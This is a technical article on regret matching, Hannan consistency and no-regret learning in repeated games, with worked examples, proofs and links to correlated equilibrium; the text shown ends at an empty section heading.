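# Regret matching and Hannan consistency in repeated games, and why such learners keep cycling

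## Repeated games, regret and equilibrium

Regret matching is a rule for choosing actions in a game that the same players play many times. After each round, a player calculates how much more they would have earned by playing each action in every round so far. They then choose among the actions that would have earned more, with probabilities proportional to the extra earnings. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proposed the rule and a finer-grained version of it in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Computer scientists now use variants of the rule to compute poker strategies.

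In the long run, a player who uses regret matching does at least as well as the best single action would have done. When all players use it, the record of play approaches a kind of equilibrium, but the probabilities with which they choose their actions can keep changing forever. Stating these results precisely requires some definitions, several of which have more than one name.

### Matching pennies, once and many times

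A finite game has a finite number of players, a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Write $a=(a_i,a_{-i})$ for one combination, where $a_{-i}$ collects the actions of everybody except $i$, and $u_i(a)$ for what player $i$ then earns. In matching pennies two players, Row and Column, each show a coin. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's:

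| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs always add to zero, which makes the game zero-sum.

A pure strategy is a single action chosen with certainty. A mixed strategy $x_i$ assigns a probability to each action, and $u_i(x)$ is player $i$'s average payoff when the players draw their actions independently. If Row shows heads with probability $p$, Column earns $1-2p$ on average from heads and $2p-1$ from tails, so Column can earn a positive average payoff unless $p$ is one half.

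A repeated game is played in rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and $a^\tau$ denotes the players' actions in round $\tau$. A learning rule turns the history so far into a mixed strategy for the next round. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) uses "strategy" for the whole multi-round rule, whereas computer scientists mostly use it for the probabilities in a single round. The single-round sense is more convenient for studying how those probabilities change.

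### External and conditional regret

External regret compares a player's record with one action played throughout. After $t$ rounds, player $i$'s external regret for action $k$ is

$$R_i^t(k)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[u_i(k,a_{-i}^\tau)-u_i(a^\tau)\right].$$

Conditional regret covers only the rounds in which the player chose some action $j$, and puts $k$ in its place there:

$$R_i^t(j,k)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau\le t:\;a_i^\tau=j}\left[u_i(k,a_{-i}^\tau)-u_i(a^\tau)\right].$$

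Five rounds of matching pennies are enough to compute both for Row.

| Round | Row shows | Column shows | Row earns | Heads would have earned | Tails would have earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | heads | heads | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | tails | heads | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | tails | heads | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | tails | tails | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | heads | heads | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | | +1 | +3 | −3 |

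Row's external regret is $(3-1)/5=0.4$ for heads and $(-3-1)/5=-0.8$ for tails. In rounds 2 to 4, when Row played tails, it earned −1 in total, while heads would have earned +1, so the conditional regret from tails to heads is $(1-(-1))/5=0.4$. The conditional regret from heads to tails, calculated from rounds 1 and 5, when Row played heads, is −0.8.

Both formulas hold the other players' actions fixed. If Row had played heads in every round, Column would hardly have kept showing heads. Regret therefore measures the gain missed against the actions the others actually played, not what a different policy would have earned.

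The two kinds of regret agree in the example because Row has only two actions. Replacing an action with itself changes nothing, so the external regret for $k$ is the sum of the conditional regrets into $k$ from all the other actions, which is a single term when there are two actions. With three actions, gains and losses in the sum can cancel. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses this cancellation to distinguish the two kinds of regret in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the winner earns 1, the loser earns −1, and each player loses 6 in a tie.

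Suppose Row and Column alternate forever between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors). Row averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, always playing paper −3.5, and always playing scissors −2.5, so Row has no positive external regret. But whenever Row played paper, he lost to scissors, and rock would have won. His conditional regret from paper to rock is therefore 1. His external regret for rock is still 0 because it adds this to his conditional regret from scissors to rock, which is −1.

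Conditional regret is also called internal regret. Hartline uses swap regret, which measures the gain from replacing every action at once with its best substitute. With finitely many actions, swap regret vanishes exactly when no conditional regret stays positive.

### Hannan consistency

A learning rule for player $i$ is Hannan-consistent if, whatever the others do,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\max_{k\in A_i}R_i^t(k)\le 0\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

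Hannan consistency means that, for any positive threshold, the player's largest external regret stays below it from some round on. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives the condition in this form, along with two other names for it, "no-regret" and "universal consistency".

The phrase "whatever the others do" includes opponents who know the player's rule and remember every past round. The only thing they don't know is the outcome of the player's current random draw, and the guarantee is impossible without that draw. Hartline's short proof of this carries over directly to matching pennies. If Row's rule is deterministic, Column can compute Row's next coin and show the opposite, so Row averages −1. Column must have shown one of the two faces at least half the time, and Row would have averaged at least 0 by always showing that face. Row's regret therefore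 never drops below 1. Fictitious play, an old rule under which a player gives the best reply to the others' past frequencies, fails Hannan consistency for this reason.

The payoff that Hannan consistency guarantees depends on how well the best fixed action does in hindsight. In matching pennies, the better of the two faces always averages at least 0, so a Hannan-consistent Row averages at least 0 in the long run against any opponent. In other games, the best fixed action may earn little, so the guarantee may be low.

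### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Hannan consistency is a property of one player's rule over time. An equilibrium is a property of a single play of the game, and it involves everybody. In a Nash equilibrium the players use independent mixed strategies $x$, and for every player $i$ and action $k$

$$u_i(k,x_{-i})\le u_i(x).$$

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, drops independence. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination $a$ from a distribution $\psi$ that everybody knows, and tells each player only his own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, given what he has heard. For every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

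$$\sum_{a:\;a_i=j}\psi(a)\left[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\right]\le 0.$$

For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the player must decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action. The condition is then a single inequality for each $k$:

$$\sum_{a}\psi(a)\left[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\right]\le 0.$$

The Hannan set is the set of all such distributions. If we replace $\psi$ with the frequencies of past play, the left-hand sides become the conditional and external regrets. The convergence theorems depend on this identity.

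Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Summing the correlated inequalities over $j$ gives the coarse one, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. Hart and Mas-Colell (2012), in *Simple Adaptive Strategies*, state that the members of the Hannan set in which the players act independently are exactly the Nash equilibria, and that the correlated and coarse sets are the same when no player has more than two actions.

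Matching pennies meets that last condition, and all three sets consist of the same single distribution. HT means that Row plays heads and Column plays tails, and so on. Row follows the instruction "heads" only if HH is at least as likely as HT, and Column follows "tails" only if HT is at least as likely as TT. The other two instructions require TT to be at least as likely as TH, and TH at least as likely as HH. These four conditions form a cycle, so all four combinations must be equally likely, with probability one quarter each.

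In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors the sets come apart:

- The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly. They tie a third of the time, and each averages −2.
- An even mixture over the six combinations without a tie is a correlated equilibrium, and each player averages 0.
- An even mixture of (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors) is a coarse correlated equilibrium only. Told to play paper, a player can infer that he faces scissors, and he would rather play rock.

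Hartline also writes that the three concepts coincide in every two-player zero-sum game. That holds for the payoffs and for each player's own frequencies, but not for joint distributions. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie pays 0, consider the distribution that puts equal weight on the three ties. No fixed action earns more than 0 against it, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "rock" would gain by switching to paper. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes a broader form of this mistake in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, where no-regret self-play is often credited with finding correlated equilibria though it is only guaranteed to find coarse ones.

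### Three things that can converge

A claim that a learning rule "converges" may refer to any of three objects. The current strategy $x_i^t$, often called the last iterate, consists of the probabilities player $i$ uses in round $t$. The average strategy is the mean of player $i$'s strategies so far. The empirical distribution gives the share of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred.

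Hartline gives an example in which the current strategies, the average strategies and the empirical distribution behave differently. The players start at (rock, scissors) in the costly-tie game and take turns playing a best reply to each other. Play moves through (rock, paper), (scissors, paper), (scissors, rock), (paper, rock) and (paper, scissors), then repeats from (rock, scissors). The current strategies never settle. The average strategies approach one third on each action, which is the Nash equilibrium. The empirical distribution approaches the even mixture over the six combinations without a tie, which is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. If the players instead played their average strategies independently, they would sometimes tie and would earn −2 a round on average, compared with 0 in the cycle.

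In two-player zero-sum games, the duality gap measures distance from equilibrium. It is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, apply it to the average strategies, the current strategies, and the best pair of strategies in any round so far. Suppose the players of matching pennies cycle through HH, HT, TT and TH. The gap of the current strategies is 2 in every round, the largest possible value, so the gap of the best pair is also 2. The gap of the average strategies is 0 after each full cycle.

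Converging to a set is also weaker than converging to a point. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the gap of the current strategies shrinks to zero, play approaches the set of Nash equilibria but may still drift along that set without settling on one. Hart and Mas-Colell give the same warning about their theorem on empirical distributions. In matching pennies the set is a single point, so the two kinds of convergence are the same.

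In computer experiments, programs often exchange whole mixed strategies instead of drawing random actions, and use expected payoffs in place of realised ones. The average of the joint distributions over all rounds then replaces the empirical distribution of play. This average generally differs from the distribution produced when both players independently use their average strategies.

### What "cycling" covers

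Writers use "cycling" for several kinds of motion that never settles. In the six-step loop above, play repeats the same strategies in the same order, though some passes through the loop may take longer than others.

Play can also return ever closer to earlier points without hitting the same point twice. A marker that moves round a circle by a fixed angle does this if no whole number of steps makes a whole number of turns. The strategies may instead keep moving irregularly, with no recognisable period. A plot of a finite run may not distinguish these cases, since an exact cycle longer than the run can look irregular.

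Current strategies can cycle while their averages converge, as in matching pennies, but in some games the averages cycle as well. Theorists once treated cycling as a failure of the learning process. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), the literature has since moved towards accepting cycles as one of the basic outcomes of learning.

### What a player has to observe

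The regret formulas use the payoff that each unused action would have earned. A player can calculate these payoffs if he knows his own payoff table and sees what the others did, or he can be told them after each round. He does not need to know the other players' payoffs, and Hart and Mas-Colell call rules that don't use them "uncoupled".

Often a player sees only the payoff from the action he took, but he can estimate the payoffs from the others. Each round he divides the payoff he received by the probability with which he chose that action, and he enters zero for every other action. If Row shows heads with probability one quarter and earns 1, he records 4 for heads and 0 for tails. Because he shows heads in only about a quarter of the rounds, his entries are right on average over many rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell use a related estimate, with a little experimentation, and show that play approaches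 approximate correlated equilibria even when the players do not know what game they are in.

These entries are noisy because an action with a tiny probability produces an enormous entry when it is played, so the player must keep trying every action now and then. Hartline's bounds for exponential weights, another Hannan-consistent rule, show the size of the effect. With $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$, expected regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ when the player sees the payoff of every action. When he sees only the payoff of the action he played, the best bound Hartline cites is $2.63\,h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 3% and 13% of the payoff range.

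## How regret matching makes regret vanish

The statistician James Hannan proved in 1957 that Hannan-consistent rules exist. He made the best replies in fictitious play slightly random by having the player add a random number to what each action would have earned so far, then take the action with the highest sum. According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, Hannan's procedures reduce average regret at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, uniformly over everything the opponent might do.

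Few people noticed Hannan's paper. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) blame its cryptic style and notation, and report that computer scientists rediscovered its significance in the 1990s. They think the term "Hannan consistency" may have first appeared in the published version of Hart and Mas-Colell's paper on adaptive strategies.

Regret matching is based on a different theorem, from Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), about when a player can steer a long-run average into a target region against any opponent. Blackwell later saw that Hannan's result follows from this theorem, and Hannan recalled hearing that Blackwell had credited him with priority.

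### Why the player has to randomise

A deterministic rule loses every round of matching pennies to an opponent who can predict it, and fictitious play can fail even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if the choices agree and 0 if they differ. Both use fictitious play, and Row starts with A while Column starts with B. In round 2, Row has seen only B and plays B, while Column has seen only A and plays A. Each has now seen one A and one B, so the two actions look equally good. If Row breaks ties in favour of B and Column in favour of A, their choices differ again in round 3 and in every later round. Both always earn 0, although either would have averaged about one half by sticking to one action. Hart and Mas-Colell use this example in their 1999 paper to show that fictitious play is not Hannan-consistent.

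With random tie-breaking, these two players would eventually coordinate by luck, but fictitious play can still fail even when there are no ties. Suppose action A's payoffs are ½, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and action B's are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... B leads after round 1 but yields 0 in round 2, which puts A ahead just before it yields 0 in round 3. The pattern continues, so from round 2 on the rule always picks the action that yields 0. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) use nearly the same sequence to defeat fictitious play in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Anyone who knows a deterministic rule can write down a damaging sequence in advance, without reacting to the player's choices.

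Hartline notes that fictitious play is optimal when each round's payoffs come independently from one fixed distribution, because past payoffs are then representative of future ones.

Adding Hannan's random numbers fixes the rule by making the choice between actions with similar totals unpredictable. On the alternating sequence above, the totals never differ by more than one half, so a player who adds large random numbers picks each action about half the time and earns about one half per round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with $m$ actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and random numbers uniform between 0 and $\sqrt{mT}$, expected total regret is at most $2\sqrt{mT}$.

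Sampled fictitious play adds noise another way: the player flips a coin for each past round and best-replies only to the rounds that came up heads. Li and Tewari (2017), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, proved that his average regret vanishes if he flips new coins for the whole history in every round. If he keeps the old flips, an opponent who reacts to his play can make his total regret grow in proportion to $T$.

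### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell studied games in which each round's payoff is a vector instead of a single number. The player's target is a closed convex set $C$ of such vectors. He can approach $C$ if he has a rule that drives the distance between his average payoff vector and $C$ to zero, whatever the opponent does.

By Blackwell's theorem, he can approach $C$ exactly when, for every half-space that contains $C$, he has one mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space whatever action the opponent takes. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The condition is much easier to check because it concerns single rounds.

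To achieve this, whenever the average payoff lies outside $C$, the player finds the nearest point of $C$ and draws a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the line from that point to the average. He then plays a mixed strategy that puts the expected payoff of the next round on $C$'s side of the boundary. The new average gives weight $t/(t+1)$ to the old average and $1/(t+1)$ to the new payoff. For large $t$ this is a short step towards the boundary, so on average the distance to $C$ shrinks. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, proves that the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $2/\sqrt T$ if all payoff vectors and points of $C$ have length at most 1.

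To apply this to regret, let each round's payoff vector list that round's regret for each action. The average vector is then the list of external regrets $R^t(k)$, with the player index dropped. Hannan consistency requires every entry to end up at or below zero, so the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. Replacing each positive regret in the average vector with zero gives the nearest point of this target. Subtracting that point from the average vector leaves the positive regrets, with zeros elsewhere. The player therefore needs a mixed strategy under which the next round's expected regret vector has no positive component in the direction of this difference.

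### The rule, and five rounds by hand

The required mixed strategy turns out to be the list of positive regrets itself, scaled so that its entries add to one. Writing $[z]^+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, Hart and Mas-Colell state the rule as

$$x^{t+1}(k)=\frac{[R^t(k)]^+}{\sum_{k'}[R^t(k')]^+}.$$

If no regret is positive, the player may choose in any way. Total regrets give the same probabilities as average ones, because dividing every regret by $t$ doesn't change their proportions, and totals are easier to work with by hand.

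The table shows one possible history of ordinary rock-paper-scissors in which Row uses the rule. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Triples are in the order rock, paper, scissors. The last column is the sum of the squares of the positive total regrets.

| Round | Row's probabilities | Row draws | Column plays | Row earns | Total regrets afterwards | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
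| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | rock | paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ | scissors | rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 14 |
| 3 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ | paper | paper | 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 0, ½, ½ | scissors | paper | +1 | −2, 2, 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 0, ⅖, ⅗ | paper | rock | +1 | −3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In round 1 Row lost with rock to paper. Paper would have tied and scored 1 more, and scissors would have won and scored 2 more. So in round 2 Row is twice as likely to play scissors as paper, and he does not play rock. After five rounds Row has earned 0, while always playing paper would have earned 2. His largest average regret is therefore 0.4, and in round 6 he would play paper with probability two thirds and scissors with probability one third.

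Regret matching and fictitious play differ in round 3. Column has played paper and rock, so Row would have earned −1 by always playing rock, +1 by always playing paper and 0 by always playing scissors. A player using fictitious play would now choose paper for certain. Row, using regret matching, still plays rock with probability one sixth, because he has earned −2, less than he would have earned by always playing rock.

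### The proof

Regret matching is Hannan-consistent, a result Hart and Mas-Colell call Theorem B. They omit the proof because it resembles their argument for conditional regrets, but it is short enough to give in full.

Let $r^t(k)=u_i(k,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)$ be the regret for action $k$ in round $t$ alone, let $S^t(k)$ be the sum of these regrets up to round $t$, and let $V^t(k)=[S^t(k)]^+$. There are $m$ actions, and $h$ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. The last column of the table gives the squared length $\|V^t\|^2=\sum_k V^t(k)^2$. If this grows only in proportion to $t$, the length grows like $\sqrt t$, and the average regret, which is a total divided by $t$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$.

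Start with the perpendicularity. Fix the history up to round $t$ and any actions of the others in round $t+1$, and write $u(k)$ for what action $k$ earns against them. Row's expected payoff is $\sum_j x^{t+1}(j)\,u(j)$, so

$$\sum_k V^t(k)\,\mathbb E\left[r^{t+1}(k)\right]=\sum_k V^t(k)\,u(k)-\Big(\sum_k V^t(k)\Big)\sum_j x^{t+1}(j)\,u(j).$$

Under regret matching, $x^{t+1}(j)$ is $V^t(j)$ divided by $\sum_k V^t(k)$, so the two terms on the right are equal and their difference is zero. If no regret is positive, $V^t$ is zero and so is the sum. The calculation works for any payoffs $u(k)$, so it holds whatever the other players do, as long as they cannot see Row's draw before they act.

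Before round 4 in the table, Row's total regrets for rock, paper and scissors were 0, 3 and 3, so Row mixed paper and scissors evenly. Against paper, Row's expected payoff was ½, so the expected regrets for the round were −1½, −½ and ½. Weighting these by the total regrets and adding gives 0 − 1½ + 1½ = 0. Against rock, the expected regrets would have been 0, 1 and −1, and the weighted sum is again zero.

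Next comes the growth of the squared length. Adding a round's regrets and then cutting off the negative entries never gives a longer vector than adding the regrets to $V^t$ directly, so

$$\|V^{t+1}\|^2\le\|V^t+r^{t+1}\|^2=\|V^t\|^2+2\,V^t\cdot r^{t+1}+\|r^{t+1}\|^2,$$

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. The middle term is zero on average, by the perpendicularity. The last term is at most $(m-1)h^2$, because the action Row actually played has zero regret in that round and each of the other $m-1$ entries is at most $h$ in size.

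In round 4, for example, Row drew scissors, which brought the squared length down from 18 to 13. If he had drawn paper, it would have risen to 25. The average of 13 and 25 is 19, so the expected increase was only 1.

Adding up over $T$ rounds gives $\mathbb E\|V^T\|^2\le(m-1)h^2T$. The largest total regret is never more than the length of $V^T$, and the average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Dividing by $T$,

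$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_k R^T(k)\Big]\le h\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{T}}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, $h=2$ and $m=3$, so the bound is $2\sqrt{2/T}$. It falls to 0.1 after 800 rounds and to 0.05 after 3,200. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a more general method to prove a bound with $m$ in place of $m-1$.

Hannan consistency must hold in almost every history, so a bound on the average over histories isn't enough. The middle term averages to zero in each round, but its sum over a single history need not be zero. That running sum is a martingale, a total whose next step is zero on average given everything so far. The step in round $t$ has variance at most $4(m-1)^2h^4t$, so the strong law of large numbers for martingales makes the sum negligible compared with $T^2$, with probability one. Hence $\|V^T\|^2/T^2$ and $\|V^T\|/T$ both go to zero with probability one, and no average regret stays above any positive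 threshold.

### Why no rule does better than $1/\sqrt T$

If Column flips a fair coin in every round of matching pennies, Row's expected payoff is 0 whatever he does. But after $T$ flips one face has come up more often than the other, by about $0.8\sqrt T$ on average, and always showing that face would have earned the difference. Every rule therefore has an expected average regret of about $0.8/\sqrt T$ against this opponent. The guarantee for regret matching in this game is $2/\sqrt T$, about two and a half times as much. Hart and Mas-Colell use the central limit theorem to make the same point, that chance alone produces deviations of order $1/\sqrt T$ against opponents who repeat a fixed mixed strategy.

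This limit applies to guarantees against arbitrary opponents. If Column always shows heads and a regret-matching Row starts with tails, Row's total regret for heads is 2 after the first round. He shows heads in every later round, so the total stays at 2 and his average regret after $T$ rounds is $2/T$.

Regret matching has a weaker guarantee than some other rules when there are many actions. Its bound on total regret grows with $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of actions. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no rule can guarantee a total regret much below $\sqrt{(T\ln m)/2}$ when $m$ and the number of rounds $T$ are both large. With a thousand actions, $\sqrt m$ is about 32, while $\sqrt{\ln m}$ is about 2.6.

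### Multiplicative weights and smooth fictitious play

Multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge, comes very close to that lower limit. Let $U^t(k)$ be the total payoff action $k$ would have earned so far. The player chooses $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta U^t(k)}$, where the step size $\eta$ sets how strongly he favours actions with higher totals. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\eta=\sqrt{(8\ln m)/T}$, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound the expected total regret by $\sqrt{(T\ln m)/2}$. The constant in Hartline's bound is almost three times as large.

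To set $\eta$ this way, the player must know in advance how many rounds there will be. If he doesn't, he can use $\eta_t=\sqrt{(8\ln m)/t}$ in round $t$, which roughly doubles the upper bound on his regret. The table shows average regret after 10,000 rounds as a percentage of the payoff range. The power rule in the second row belongs to Hart and Mas-Colell's general class, described below.

| Rule | Bound on expected total regret | 10 actions | 1,000 actions |
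| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret matching | $\sqrt{(m-1)T}$ | 3.0% | 31.6% |
| Regrets to the power $2\ln m-1$ | $\sqrt{eT(2\ln m-1)}$ | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Multiplicative weights, $T$ unknown | about $2\sqrt{(T\ln m)/2}$ | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Multiplicative weights, $T$ known | $\sqrt{(T\ln m)/2}$ | 1.1% | 1.9% |

These worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to which rule does best in a particular game. They also leave out random variation in the player's own draws. For multiplicative weights, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's results imply at most a 1% chance that this variation adds more than 1.5 percentage points to average regret over 10,000 rounds.

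Multiplicative weights is also an example of regularised learning. A regularised learner picks the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_k x(k)\,U^t(k)+\frac1\eta\,v(x),$$

where $v$ is a strictly concave function that rewards spreading the probabilities out. Without $v$ this is fictitious play. With $v$ equal to the entropy, $-\sum_k x(k)\ln x(k)$, the solution is exactly multiplicative weights, and other choices of $v$ give other rules.

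Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's smooth fictitious play, from 1995, has nearly the same form, but the player maximises the average past payoff plus $\lambda v(x)$, with $\lambda$ fixed. This is equivalent to using total payoffs with a step size of $1/(\lambda t)$. A fixed $\lambda$ leaves some regret. If Column always shows heads in matching pennies, and Row uses entropy for $v$ with $\lambda=½$, Row keeps showing tails in about 1.8% of rounds forever, and his average regret stays near 0.036. A smaller fixed $\lambda$ reduces this regret but never to zero. Multiplicative weights with $\eta_t$ proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, so the average regret vanishes.

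### The general class

Hart and Mas-Colell asked in 1999 which rules based only on the player's own regrets are Hannan-consistent. They found two conditions that together are enough:

- The probabilities are proportional to the gradient of some continuously differentiable function $P$ of the regrets, called a potential. The gradient is the direction in which $P$ increases fastest.
- Whenever some regret is positive, the average of the regrets, weighted by the probabilities, is positive too. In other words, the mixed strategy would have earned more against the others' past frequencies than the player actually earned.

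The proof resembles the one above, with $P$ in place of the length of the positive regrets. Taking $P$ to be the $p$-norm of the positive regrets, for any $p$ above 1, gives a rule that plays each action $k$ with probability proportional to $([R^t(k)]^+)^{p-1}$. This rule is regret matching when $p=2$, where $P$ is the length itself, and the power rule in the table when $p=2\ln m$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the bound for the power rule.

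The continuous differentiability condition excludes both ends of this family. As $p$ grows, the rule puts nearly all its probability on the action with the highest regret and approaches fictitious play. As $p$ falls towards 1, it approaches a rule that gives equal probability to every action with positive regret. Hart and Mas-Colell show that an opponent can keep the player's regret positive under either extreme, even in the two-action coordination game. In both cases the probabilities jump when the regrets cross a line, and the opponent can hold play near the jump.

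A smooth rule can fail too if it does not come from a potential. Hart and Mas-Colell construct a game with vector payoffs in which the player's chosen direction is rotated by a fixed angle from the one Blackwell's strategy would use. The opponent keeps pushing the average payoff sideways, so the average never gets close to the target.

### Better replies, and no step size

Fictitious play and its smooth versions put all or nearly all of the probability on best replies to the others' past frequencies. Regret matching divides all of it among the better replies, meaning the actions that would have earned more than the player did. The player therefore has to keep track of what he has earned, which is unnecessary in fictitious play because his past payoffs don't affect which action would have earned the most in total.

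Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, within their framework, any rule that satisfies both conditions must use the player's realised average payoff. Smooth fictitious play does not use it, and some regret remains as a result. Multiplicative weights does not use it either, but the theorem does not apply because the method's probabilities depend on the number of rounds as well as the average regrets.

Regret matching has no step size to set. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 or adding a constant to them leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the player doesn't need to know the payoff range or the number of rounds. With multiplicative weights, a player who underestimates the payoff range by a factor of 100 reacts 100 times too strongly. The clipped variant RM+ doesn't need a step size either, but conditional regret matching needs one constant to keep its switching probabilities from adding up to more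 than one.

The drawback is that the rule responds only to the proportions between regrets. A player whose total regrets are 0.01 and 0 plays the first action with certainty, just as he would if they were 1,000 and 0. When all the regrets are small, a single round can therefore switch his strategy from one action to another.

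## From vanishing regret to correlated equilibrium

If every player's external regrets vanish, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If their conditional regrets vanish too, it approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Both proofs take only a few lines. Making conditional regrets vanish is harder, and ordinary regret matching does not guarantee it when a player has three or more actions.

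### Regrets as equilibrium conditions

Write $\psi^t(a)$ for the share of the first $t$ rounds in which the players chose the combination $a$. Two rounds with the same combination add the same amount to a regret, so we can group the rounds by combination:

$$R_i^t(j,k)=\sum_{a:\;a_i=j}\psi^t(a)\left[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\right].$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the left-hand side of the correlated equilibrium condition, with $\psi^t$ in place of $\psi$. In the five rounds of matching pennies above, the players showed HH twice, TH twice and TT once. Row's conditional regret from tails to heads is therefore $0.4\times2+0.2\times(-2)=0.4$, the same as before.

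After any finite number of rounds, the empirical distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has a positive conditional regret. If some regrets are positive but none exceeds $\varepsilon$, it is a correlated $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, meaning each inequality may fail by up to $\varepsilon$.

The long-run statement needs one more step, because $\psi^t$ may keep moving. Suppose all conditional regrets fall to zero or below in the limit, but $\psi^t$ is at least some fixed distance from the set of correlated equilibria in infinitely many rounds. The distributions form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of these $\psi^t$ converges to a distribution $\psi$ that is also outside the correlated set. But regrets depend continuously on the distribution, so $\psi$ satisfies every inequality and is a correlated equilibrium, a contradiction. Conversely, if $\psi^t$ approaches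 the correlated set, the regrets fall to zero or below in the limit because they are continuous.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove the equivalence this way for any sequence of play. Summing over all combinations $a$, not just those with $a_i=j$, gives the external regrets, and the same argument links these to the coarse correlated equilibria. The players need not use the same rule. If one uses regret matching and the other multiplicative weights, both have vanishing external regret, so the record of play approaches the Hannan set.

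Players who draw their actions independently in every round can still produce a correlated record, because their probabilities depend on the same history. For example, if both players show heads in the first half of the rounds and tails in the second half, their draws are independent in each round, but the record contains only HH and TT.

### Conditional regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure starts from the action a player chose last. Call it $j$. The player switches to another action $k$ with probability

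$$x^{t+1}(k)=\frac{1}{\mu}\left[R^t(j,k)\right]^+,$$

and otherwise plays $j$ again. The constant $\mu$ must be larger than $m-1$ times the biggest payoff difference that a change of action can make, where $m$ is the number of actions. The switching probabilities then always add up to less than one, so the player always has some chance of staying. A larger $\mu$ makes switching rarer.

The hand-played game of rock-paper-scissors shows how this differs from ordinary regret matching. After four rounds, Row's total conditional regrets were:

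| Row played | Rock instead | Paper instead | Scissors instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | – | 1 | 2 |
| Paper | −1 | – | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | – |

Row had just played scissors, so only the bottom row matters. His average regret from scissors to paper is ¼. $\mu$ must exceed 4, and with $\mu=5$ he switches to paper with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays with scissors. Under ordinary regret matching he would play paper with probability 0.4 and scissors with probability 0.6.

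Because the divisor is fixed, the chance of switching shrinks as the regrets shrink, which does not happen under ordinary regret matching. Players who use the conditional rule tend to repeat the same action for longer and longer stretches.

Hart and Mas-Colell's main theorem is that if every player uses this rule, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. If each player also picks an action at random with a small fixed probability in every round, play approaches the set of correlated $\varepsilon$-equilibria, and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as that probability does. Like ordinary regret matching, the rule is uncoupled.

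### Why a player must sometimes stay put

Suppose the players in the coordination game where fictitious play failed always switch when the other action has positive regret. Row starts with A and Column with B. Both regret their choice, so both switch, and the next round is (B, A). Row has now played B once, against A, so he regrets that too, and Column likewise regrets playing A. Both switch back, and play alternates between (A, B) and (B, A) forever. Each player always earns 0, while a fixed action would have averaged ½, so the record of play is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

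Inertia breaks the pattern. Let $\mu=2$. After the first round each player's regret is 1, so each switches with probability ½, and the chance that exactly one switches is also ½. Suppose Column switches to A. In the second round B would have earned Row nothing, so Row's regret from A to B falls from 1 to 0. Column has played A only once, successfully, so it has no positive regret from A to B, and neither player ever switches again.

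Hart and Mas-Colell stress that the chance of staying with the current action is enough to end the cycle here. The players don't need to experiment at random, and they give zero probability to any other action without positive regret.

### Playing the stationary distribution

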